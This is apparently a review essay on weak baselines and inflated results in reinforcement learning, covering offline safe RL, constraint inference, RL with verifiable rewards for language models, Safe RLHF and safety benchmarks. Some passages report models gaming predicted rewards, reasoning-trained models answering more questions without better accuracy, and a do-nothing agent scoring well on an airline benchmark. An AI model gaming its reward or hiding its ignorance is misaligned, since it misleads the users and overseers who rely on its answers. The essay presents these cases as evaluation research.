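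In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduce Boundary-to-Region, which starts with the same filter as BC-Safe. It then changes the cost input and trains a transformer like CDT on the remaining episodes. For an episode with a total cost of 10 under a limit of 40, CDT's cost input would start at 10, so CDT would learn from it how to act when the user asks for 10. Few recorded episodes have a cost near 40. Su and colleagues add 30 to the input at every step, so it starts at 40 and ends at 30. The network can then learn from every safe episode how to act when the limit is 40. The new input is the remaining budget, much like the extra input in Sootla and colleagues' method.

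Both papers used DSRL's limits and number of seeds:

| Suite | BC-Safe | TraC | Boundary-to-Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.73 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Tasks within the limit | 31 of 38 | 34 of 38 | 35 of 38 |

So later methods do beat BC-Safe. On all nine MetaDrive tasks, they earn three to four times its return at about the same cost, a gain far too large and consistent to be chance. The gains on Safety-Gymnasium are small, and TraC's comes with a higher average cost. Three seeds are too few to tell whether TraC or Boundary-to-Region is better in the first two suites.

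It is less clear which part of each method is responsible for its results. On MetaDrive, TraC's desirable set is the top quarter of the safe episodes by return, while BC-Safe copies all the safe episodes. The obvious missing baseline is plain behavior cloning on that same quarter. On three tasks, Gong and colleagues trained TraC on the desirable episodes alone. It already had a high return and a fairly low cost, and adding the undesirable episodes improved the result further. They also chose several of TraC's settings separately for each suite. The baseline averages are identical to those published in 2023, so the baselines apparently were not retuned.

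Haroon and Fleming tried a related shortcut. They took episodes already filtered for safety and kept the half with the highest return. On the four tasks where a statistical test had confirmed that the filtered set was mostly safe, cost stayed within the limit but return barely changed. On Hopper, where the filter had missed many unsafe episodes, the average cost rose to 82 against a limit of 20, because the episodes with the highest return also tended to have the highest cost. Choosing by return is therefore risky unless the safety filter has already worked. None of these were driving tasks, so plain cloning of good safe episodes might still explain much of the gain on MetaDrive.

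Su and colleagues tested the components of their method on nine tasks. Cost rose markedly when they removed the filter. When they kept the filter but removed the new cost input, cost also rose and return did not change. The filter is therefore still essential in a method that beats BC-Safe, and adding the transformer raises return. A version with no cost input at all would have been a useful further control.

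On MetaDrive, Boundary-to-Region's lead over TraC in return is 0.37 using Su and colleagues' results for TraC, but 0.19 using Gong and colleagues' earlier ones. Su and colleagues list TraC with a return of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05, whereas Gong and colleagues reported 0.53 and 0.55. The lower cost suggests that TraC ran with much more cautious settings in the newer comparison.

### Fewer labels, and the controls that BC-Safe lacked

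Haroon and Fleming's own method is for cases where nobody can write down a reliable cost function. A person might still be able to say which of two short clips looks safer. The method trains a network to give each situation a safety value, so that

> P(clip A is safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A)))

where V(A) and V(B) are the total values of the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, clip A is safer with a probability of 88%. Each recorded episode gets the average value of its situations as a score, and behaviour cloning copies the episodes that score above a threshold.

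To set the threshold, someone judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes went over the limit. The procedure begins with the top 15% of scores, which will include about 30 of the 200. It accepts that set only if the sample makes it unlikely that more than a quarter of the set is unsafe. If 30 judged episodes fall in the set, it passes only if at most four of them are unsafe. The procedure then tries looser thresholds until one fails. The chance of approving a set that is more than a quarter unsafe is at most 10%. If the first threshold fails, the method still returns a cautious selection but marks it as uncertified.

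This guarantee covers the training data but not the policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the clone had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20.

The method kept cost within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, the same number as BC-Safe. CDT did so on five, or seven with the best cost target for each task, CPQ on four and COptiDICE on two. BC-Safe had the higher return on 13 of the 15 tasks, so the new method doesn't beat it, but the new method takes moderately less labelling effort. It used 1,000 comparisons and 200 judgements per task, while BC-Safe needs a yes-or-no judgement for each of the roughly 2,300 to 2,500 episodes in a typical DSRL task. Comparing short clips is also easier than judging whole episodes, but all the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human labels.

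The controls are the most useful part for judging BC-Safe-style methods in general. A filter leaves fewer episodes and usually lower returns, and either change might reduce cost without any real information about safety. Haroon and Fleming therefore cloned three other selections, each with as many episodes as the truly safe set:

- Randomly chosen episodes gave an unsafe policy on 14 of the 15 tasks.
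- The episodes with the highest return gave an unsafe policy on all 15.
- The episodes with the lowest return gave a safe policy on eight, but were badly unsafe on four of the five speed-limit tasks.

The first result rules out the size of the training set as an explanation. The third shows that low ambition explains part of the safety on some tasks, but not the overall result of 12 safe tasks out of 15. Another filter, which used full cost labels to keep safe segments instead of whole safe episodes, produced safe policies on only two tasks.

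Haroon and Fleming also tested a simpler baseline, an ordinary classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no labels without clip comparisons. It was safe on 11 tasks, compared with 12 for their method. One task is too small a difference to show that the comparisons help choose safer data. Haroon and Fleming say the comparisons are useful mainly because they leave the 200 labels free for checking the selection.

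They also retrained CDT on the selections that had passed the test. All 36 runs across four tasks stayed within the limit, including those on two navigation tasks where CDT had exceeded it by nearly 50% when trained on the full data. With a looser test that allowed 40% unsafe episodes, CDT exceeded the limit on at least one selection for every navigation task. Unsafe episodes in the training data thus seem to cause much of CDT's trouble staying within the limit, which fits the finding that Boundary-to-Region needs its filter.

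### Working out the constraint from experts

Sometimes the data has no cost labels. For example, engineers who want to replace an old power-network controller may have years of records in which human operators kept the network safe by following unwritten rules. Copying the operators would reproduce their inefficiencies along with their caution. Inverse constrained RL tries to learn only the constraint, so that a new policy can get more reward while satisfying it.

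It assumes that the reward r is known and looks for a cost function c that explains why the experts passed up reward. If J(π, f) is the average total of f over the episodes that policy π produces, the problem is

> max over c, max over λ, min over π: J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The innermost step trains a policy to maximize reward minus the penalty. The middle step adjusts the multiplier λ, and the outermost step changes the cost function c. Suppose an agent could get more reward by running past a line that the experts never cross. The agent crosses it, so the outermost step raises c beyond the line until crossing no longer increases reward minus the penalty. After each change to c, the two inner steps must solve a new constrained RL problem.

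Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the middle step is unnecessary. The policy only ever sees the product λc. A cost of 4 with a multiplier of 0.5 gives the same penalty as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2. When the cost function is fixed in advance, λ has to find the right scale, but here the algorithm is learning the cost function anyway and can learn the scale with it. The problem becomes

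> max over c, min over π: J(expert, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

This is ordinary inverse RL, which infers someone's goals from their behavior, except that part of the reward is already known. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution if multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed one. Earlier methods often broke this condition by using a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, since doubling an output of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is outside that range.

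They tested two versions. The basic version clips the learned cost to a fixed positive range and rescales the rewards to compensate. Strictly speaking, the clipping also breaks the condition. The fuller version drops the clipping and adds a term that pushes the cost towards zero wherever the experts went. It also predicts reward and cost with separate networks, and periodically resets part of the cost network so that this network can adapt as c changes.

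The five tasks were Ant, Half-Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum, and most of them limited where the robot could go. Hugessen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and measured the return earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. They summarised both measures over all tasks in four ways, including the interquartile mean (IQM), with bootstrap intervals as Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

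The main comparison was with MECL, a standard method with all three steps. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four summaries, and its return was usually higher, though not always significantly. The fuller version had a significantly higher return on all four and a lower violation rate on three. The four summaries describe the same runs, so they are not independent evidence.

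An earlier inverse RL baseline, GACL, had made the simple approach look worse than it is. When some Half-Cheetah demonstrations contained violations, GACL earned no reward before its first violation, and earlier work had concluded that the three-step method coped better with imperfect experts. Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test with 20%, 50% and 80% unsafe demonstrations. Their version of the simple approach earned more reward than MECL on average at all three levels, although the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods had violation rates near zero.

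Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge a serious confound in the comparison. They trained their policies with SAC, while MECL used PPO. SAC far outscored PPO on Half-Cheetah in Raffin and colleagues' experiments, so part of the gain in return could come from using SAC. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild MECL with SAC, but it performed worse than the published version. That could mean that the middle step works badly with SAC, or just that their version needed more tuning.

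The results also varied a lot between seeds. On two of the five tasks, the intervals for both measures overlapped with MECL's. On the other three, at least one of the five variants they tried had a clearly higher return with a similar violation rate, but picking the best of five variants for each task inflates the apparent gain. The evidence supports their cautious conclusion that inverse RL can compete with the three-step method, but it doesn't show that inverse RL is always better. Their case for ease of use is stronger, since they tuned only one learning rate per task, while the earlier methods had many settings specific to each environment.

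### Moving the constraint to a new environment

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) compares the two approaches in theory and in experiments. The reward-based approach learns a correction to the reward that makes the experts' behaviour optimal, while the other infers an explicit constraint. Yue and colleagues found that the reward-based approach needs less data to solve the original problem, but the explicit constraint does better when the policy has to work in a new environment, where the reward correction may no longer keep the policy safe.

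The correction can fail when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden area earns 1 extra point, and the agent has learned a penalty of 2 that is enough to deter it. If the same shortcut earns 5 extra points in the new environment, the penalty of 2 no longer deters the agent. An explicit constraint forbids the shortcut however many points it earns, and a Lagrangian method would raise its multiplier until the penalty outweighed the extra points.

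Hugessen and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that the function they learn equals the constraint up to a constant factor, so an engineer can use it as a cost in a new task with a new multiplier. They also push the learned cost to be positive, so that it can discourage behaviour but not reward it. If this works, the middle step is unnecessary for learning the constraint but is needed again when someone reuses it. The comparisons with MECL do not test this, because each policy ran on the task where it had learned the penalty.

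## Language model training: weak baselines, uninformative rewards and safety scores

A language model also learns first from recorded data, by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers, which is a form of behaviour cloning, and may follow this with RL. Here the model is the policy, a prompt takes the place of the sensor readings, and each response receives a reward. When a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a maths problem's answer key or by running tests on code, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No program can check whether an answer is helpful or harmful, so developers collect human judgements of pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. RL on that network's scores is called RL from human feedback (RLHF).

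Most of the RLVR studies below use GRPO, a relative of PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four responses is correct, the rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then makes the correct response more likely and the others less likely.

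### Thirty questions

By early 2025, many teams had applied RLVR to small open models and reported large gains on maths tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the released models under one set of rules. One of the most popular tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

A model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it computes, so its answers change with the seed even without retraining. Over 20 evaluation seeds, scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computing clusters moved its score by up to 8. With the same settings, s1.1-7B scored 22.2% on one common evaluation program and 17.7% on another.

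Hochlehnert and colleagues then fixed the software and hardware, chose the best sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten seeds on the small tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested some of the same models separately, averaging 32 attempts per question. These are the AIME'24 scores of three models that different teams had trained with RL from the same starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B:

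| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The starting model scored 28.7 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, so Open-RS3 gained one point. The two re-evaluations agree fairly well, and their scores are below the published score for every model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that most of these methods give no significant improvement, because their average scores fall within the starting model's range across seeds. That test is too strict, since an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. STILL-3 leads its starting model by 6.0 points on AIME'24, or about 2.6 standard errors. But that standard error only reflects variation between runs on the same 30 questions. On AIME'25, the following year's test, STILL-3 leads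 by 1.7 points, while DeepScaleR leads by about 8 points on both tests. DeepScaleR's improvement looks real, but STILL-3's may not extend beyond the older questions.

RL did clearly help models that had not yet had much other training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and three RL methods raised this to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so the RL methods still did worse than an existing alternative. One RL model, Open Reasoner Zero, was trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and did beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version of that model on five of the six tests, scoring 83.9% against 77.1% on MATH-500.

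Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model gave the most consistent gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model it started from. This is behaviour cloning from a stronger model, whose solutions provide information that RL on answer keys does not have. The result supports using such solutions where they are available, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two learning algorithms.

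### How much one training run differs from the next

Ten evaluation seeds don't measure how much results vary between training runs. In the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs of the same configuration. With that much variation, the seed-count formula from the Atari section gives 16 training seeds per method to confirm a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

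These seed counts depend on the square of the standard deviation, so they don't apply to setups where runs vary less. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with weights in a 4-bit format varied about a third as much between runs, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about 7. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine learning work, reports a standard deviation of only 1.0 point over three RL runs. With that much variation, four seeds would be enough to detect a two-point gain. But three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If run scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 points.

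A large enough gain is still convincing despite this uncertainty. SPICE, the method proposed in *MLToolBench*, beat RL that rewarded only final outcomes by an average of 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and 5.0 points on new ones. Every SPICE run beat every run of the simpler method on both. Both methods used the same optimisation settings, which is a reasonable control, but the clipping results in CRAX showed that this is not the same as tuning each method separately.

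Running more seeds also can't correct a misleading test. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its baseline by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely next word. When the evaluation let it reason at length before answering, it scored 23.6 points below the baseline, averaged over four seeds. In another case, a checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. The 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

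### A random reward and a low starting score

The most surprising RLVR result of 2025 came from replacing the reward with noise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1:

- The answer is correct.
- The answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training.
- The response puts something in an answer box, whatever it is.
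- A coin toss comes up heads.
- The answer matches a label known to be wrong.

All five rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 49.4%. Random rewards added 21.4 points and wrong labels added 24.1, compared with 29.1 for correct answers.

The starting score looks too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on RL for language models, including this one, against Qwen's official figures and the results in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. They found that most had substantially understated the model's score before RL. In quite a few cases, the model after RL scored lower than the starting model did when evaluated properly. In those cases, a better prompt, the recommended sampling settings or a more careful way of extracting the answer from the output would have raised the score as much as the training did.

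For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the higher starting score is Hochlehnert and colleagues' 64.3%. The last column below sets the trained models against it:

| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 | +12.2 |
| Wrong label | 24.1 | 73.5 | +9.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Answer box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

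These differences mix two evaluations, so they are not corrected gains. The prompt and settings that raise the starting model's score might raise the trained models' scores too. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this model is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes gave it a high score before training. The table still shows that most, though perhaps not all, of the random reward's 21-point gain could come from making up for poor elicitation of the starting model.

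A fair check must evaluate both models the same way. Lyu (2026) did this for a different set of tests in *Same Answer, New Box*. Researchers often train models on maths and then report gains on multiple-choice questions in other subjects to show that the skill transfers. A program called an extractor finds each answer in the model's text. Some extractors accept only answers in a box, so a model gets credit for writing B in a box but not for writing "The correct answer is B".

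Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, with extractors from public code and with one that accepts a stated answer in either place. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after RL, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the more tolerant one. So 82% of the gain came from changes in where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when independent language models read the responses instead, and still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box.

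Lyu chose the prompts and, for some of the extractors, the tests to pair them with, so the 82% figure does not describe published scores. The effect also nearly vanished for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe, and on free-form maths problems, where both models already boxed almost every answer. Outside those cases, researchers can easily rule the effect out because they don't have to retrain any models.

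### Why a coin toss might teach something

A stronger baseline explains some, but not all, of the gains from training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues now attribute the gains to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. With a clip setting of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a word's probability beyond 60% if it starts at 50%, or beyond 1.2% if it starts at 1%. Outputs that are already likely can therefore gain more probability in absolute terms than unlikely ones. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues similarly found that GRPO moved towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not.

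Such a drift could strengthen Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code while working on a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and after training with uninformative rewards, over 90% did. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the habit can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The mix of 65% and 35% gives the starting score of 49.4%. If every answer used code and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the score would be 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Something else must also have improved, perhaps including how the model formatted its answers.

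Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculate that it had at least 17 times less effect on the update than the rest of the signal. Turning clipping off often improved the score. They also got gains from random rewards on a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, and on the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B.

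They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If n of G sampled responses are correct, the expected loss of useful signal from random rewards is

> n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so the formula by itself doesn't favour strong models over very weak ones. The loss also equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards push the model neither towards correct answers nor away from them. The argument explains why a strong model might suffer little harm, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the model gets better.

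Contamination may also explain why random rewards help some models. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama model, which it attributes to test questions in Qwen's training data. The main evidence, reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

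Tu and colleagues ran a similar probe, removing a fifth of each MATH-500 question. The Qwen model still answered 58.0% correctly, close to its 64.3% on complete questions, which is strong evidence of memorisation. On the newer AIME'25, it answered none of the shortened questions correctly, but this adds little evidence because it solves only 8.7% of the complete ones.

Memorised questions can't explain every gain from uninformative rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with public training data. Random rewards barely improved early checkpoints but sometimes produced large gains in checkpoints from after training had moved on to a curated mix of high-quality and task-focused text. The problems were new, so they can't have leaked into the training data, though the later checkpoints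 may have been trained on similar ones.

In the most careful of these experiments, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same recorded responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6, so the result depends on the model as well as on the responses it learns from. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, and reporting only that run would greatly overstate the usual effect of a random reward.

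The code habit doesn't explain every case either. In *Mirage or Method* (2025), uninformative rewards helped Llama on two types of reasoning task, even though Llama almost never used code on them. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clip settings. That seems right, and there may well be several causes.

Even without settling the cause, researchers can use a random reward as a control for any new reward, just as a policy without sensors is a control for a task that should require them. If a proposed reward does no better than a random one on the same model, researchers haven't shown that its content matters. Shao and colleagues also tested two recent methods that need very few correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve other model families. Testing the methods on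 a second family would have revealed this from the start.

### More attempts and fewer refusals

A model can also score higher because it gets more attempts. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. Tu and colleagues warn that some papers give the RL model many attempts and the baseline only one or a few. They tested published RL models with matched settings and compared 14 results with the published scores. Eight scores fell and six rose, with an average fall of about 2 points. On AIME'24, six of seven fell. The comparison shows how much a score depends on how it is measured, but it doesn't include the starting models, so it can't show how much of RL's gain remains under matched settings.

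Giving the RL-trained model and its starting model more attempts helps show what RL changed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RL made correct answers more likely in a few attempts but reduced the range of problems that the model could solve in many. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not find a consistent reduction. In their tests, DeepScaleR scored higher than its starting model on AIME'24 by 9.0 points with one attempt and by 0.2 with ten. On AIME'25, the differences were 4.4 and 2.2 points. The one-attempt gain is still useful because most users see only one answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve new kinds of problem.

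The most important drawback for safety is that a model may stop admitting ignorance. Tu and colleagues gave factual questions to three families of models and counted how many went unanswered. They also measured accuracy on questions that all the models in a family had attempted, and calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident and right 30% of the time has a gap of 0.6.

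| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, supervised reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
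| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RL | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen models with reasoning training answered far more questions than those without it, but were no more accurate on the questions both answered. If such a model answers 1,000 extra questions and gets 10% right, its score on a test that counts only correct answers rises by 100, even though it also gives 900 more wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, improved in both accuracy and calibration.

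Supervised training on reasoning examples cut the number of unanswered questions by about as much as RL did, and its calibration error was slightly higher than RL's at both sizes, so RL is probably not the cause. Tu and colleagues also say that the problem is not unique to RLVR. Without the supervised models as a control, the table would have looked like evidence that RL was to blame.

### Safe RLHF and its simpler rivals

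Some developers have used the penalty methods from robot control to make language models less harmful. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. As *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes it, the method trains a reward model on human preferences about which response is more helpful, and a cost model on separate preferences about which is less harmful. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the language model to maximise reward within a limit on average cost, as it does for the robots.

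In Safety Gym, the simulator counts every unsafe step, but in Safe RLHF both the reward and the cost are predictions, and the policy learns to score well on those predictions. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, the multiplier never rises in response to it. Even a reward computed by a program can fail to measure what it was meant to measure. Verma found that a search agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

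Several later methods drop the RL. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *BSO* (2026) describes four of them:

- SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then trains the result for safety.
- CDPO scores each response by r − λc, as a Lagrangian method does, and relabels the pairs accordingly.
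- CAN works out the best multiplier from recorded data and then builds preference pairs with it.
- SafeDPO swaps the two responses whenever people preferred an unsafe one to a safe one.

Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. With λ at 0.3, CDPO scores A at 2.4 and B at 2.0, so A is still preferred. With λ at 1, the scores are 1 and 2, so B is preferred. If the labels mark A as unsafe and B as safe, SafeDPO makes B the preferred response without any multiplier. This leaves less to tune, but it doesn't account for how harmful a response is or how much helpfulness is lost by switching.

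Wachi and colleagues, who introduced SACPO in 2024, reported that it made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. This fits the pattern of simple methods catching up, but showing that the RL was unnecessary would require tuning both methods equally. PPO has many more settings than DPO, and a Safe RLHF model trained once with its original settings is only one point on the frontier between helpfulness and harm. The StarCraft and CRAX results show how much a single poor PPO setting can hurt performance. A better test, needed whichever method had won, would train each method at several levels of strictness, with the same number of trial runs, and compare the whole frontiers.

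Comparisons of this kind also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. Tu and colleagues report that small changes to the judge's prompt, such as reordering the options or moving an instruction, can shift scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend scoring the same responses with several versions of the prompt and publishing the spread of scores.

A language model can score well on harmlessness by refusing every request, just as a robot can avoid accidents by staying still, so a harmlessness score should be reported with a helpfulness score. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* plots each model's average safety score against how often its answers are more helpful than the starting model's. It also breaks safety down by category of harm, which matters because a good average can hide a category in which the model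 is still unsafe.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A model's safety score can also rise without any work on its safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, found this for many benchmarks. Ren and colleagues first gave each of several dozen models a single capability score based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component of these results, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

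The benchmarks that mostly tracked capability included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions; ETHICS, which tests moral judgements; and MT-Bench, which rates chat answers and often serves as a measure of alignment. Tests of social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harmful behaviour in text adventures tracked capability much less. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

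A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. The correlation describes differences between models that vary in size, data and training, so it doesn't show how one safety technique affects one model. If a technique raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general capability, the correlation is no reason to dismiss the gain.

A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a safety benchmark is good, since random scores would also be independent of capability. Researchers can use Ren and colleagues' criterion to identify tests that duplicate existing ones, but they still have to show that the remaining tests measure a real danger.

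The correlations may also change with new models and training methods. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was one of the measures that followed capability only weakly. In Tu and colleagues' three families, the RL models' calibration error and accuracy both got worse for the two Qwen sizes and both improved for DeepSeek. This is partly arithmetic, because when a model is far too confident, higher accuracy narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. Three comparisons are too few to overturn the 2024 result, but they are a reason to check whether stated confidence changed before crediting a model with better self-knowledge.

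### An agent that does nothing

Language models increasingly act as agents that use tools and change files or databases instead of just answering. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing, like the parked robot, can score well on one such benchmark. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests about bookings, some of which are impossible under the airline's rules. For those requests, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent scored 38%, more than one built on GPT-4o.

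Including impossible requests is sensible because a good agent should refuse them, but the benchmark scores them poorly. The database stays unchanged whether the agent reads the rules and explains its refusal or never responds at all. To fix this, the benchmark would have to check the reply to the customer as well as the database, and report results for impossible requests separately from results for requests the agent could fulfil.

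## What the cases share, and how to design an evaluation that shows real improvement

In most of the cases so far, a fairly easy check changed the conclusion. The table lists the main claims, the simple method used to test each one, and the result of the fairer comparison.

| Claim | Simple method | Source of inflation | Result for the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC outruns DDPG on Half-Cheetah | DDPG with tuned settings | Poorly tuned baseline, unreported random start | Tied, possibly won |
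| CURL beats older methods on Atari 100k | DER, a retuned Rainbow | CURL reported the best of ten evaluations | Won |
| DrQ gains 82% over DER | Dueling network from 2016 | Weak choice of baseline | Roughly tied |
| Simulated running needs deep networks | Linear policies, random search | Tasks needed less skill than researchers assumed | Won on compute, lost to SAC on speed |
| StarCraft teams need methods like QMIX | Independent PPO | Settings that made PPO fail | Won or tied on 21 of 23 maps |
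| CPO keeps cost near the limit | PPO and TRPO with an adjustable penalty | Easier tasks in the original tests | Won on cost only |
| PID control improves the penalty | Plain update rule | Ranking changes with the cost limit | Tied on final policies, lost on stability |
| ADRC cuts violations by up to 74% | PID penalty | Best of several settings against one | Lost, by about 24% on average |
| FOCOPS far outscores penalties at pushing a block | PPO-Lagrangian with a smaller clip setting | A default that hurt only the PPO methods | Won on that task |
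| CDT beats earlier offline methods on safety and return | Copying only safe episodes | Averages that hid unsafe tasks | Won on safety only |
| Learning a constraint takes three nested steps | Plain inverse RL | Weak earlier version of the baseline | Won on most measures, with a stronger RL algorithm |
| Random rewards add 21 points in maths | The untrained model, prompted properly | Starting score too low | Lost, by perhaps 6 points |
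| A GPT-4o agent can serve airline customers | An agent that does nothing | Score ignored the reply to the customer | Won |

Researchers usually recheck a result because they already doubt it, so the table can't show how often new methods fall short of their claims. Several complex methods also held up under this kind of check. SPR beat DER once the comparison used more than 15 runs, and Boundary-to-Region earned four times the return of safe-episode copying on the driving tasks at about the same cost.

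In seven of the 13 rows, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be. More seeds would have made those comparisons more precise but no fairer, so an evaluation has to address the baselines and their tuning before the statistics.

### Write the rules down first

Before the first run, the researchers should write down what they expect to find, the smallest gain that would matter, the cost limits, and the lowest return that counts as doing the task. Otherwise they can keep looking until some measure favours the new method. Patterson and colleagues warn against this and against dropping runs in which training diverges, since divergence may be how the method fails.

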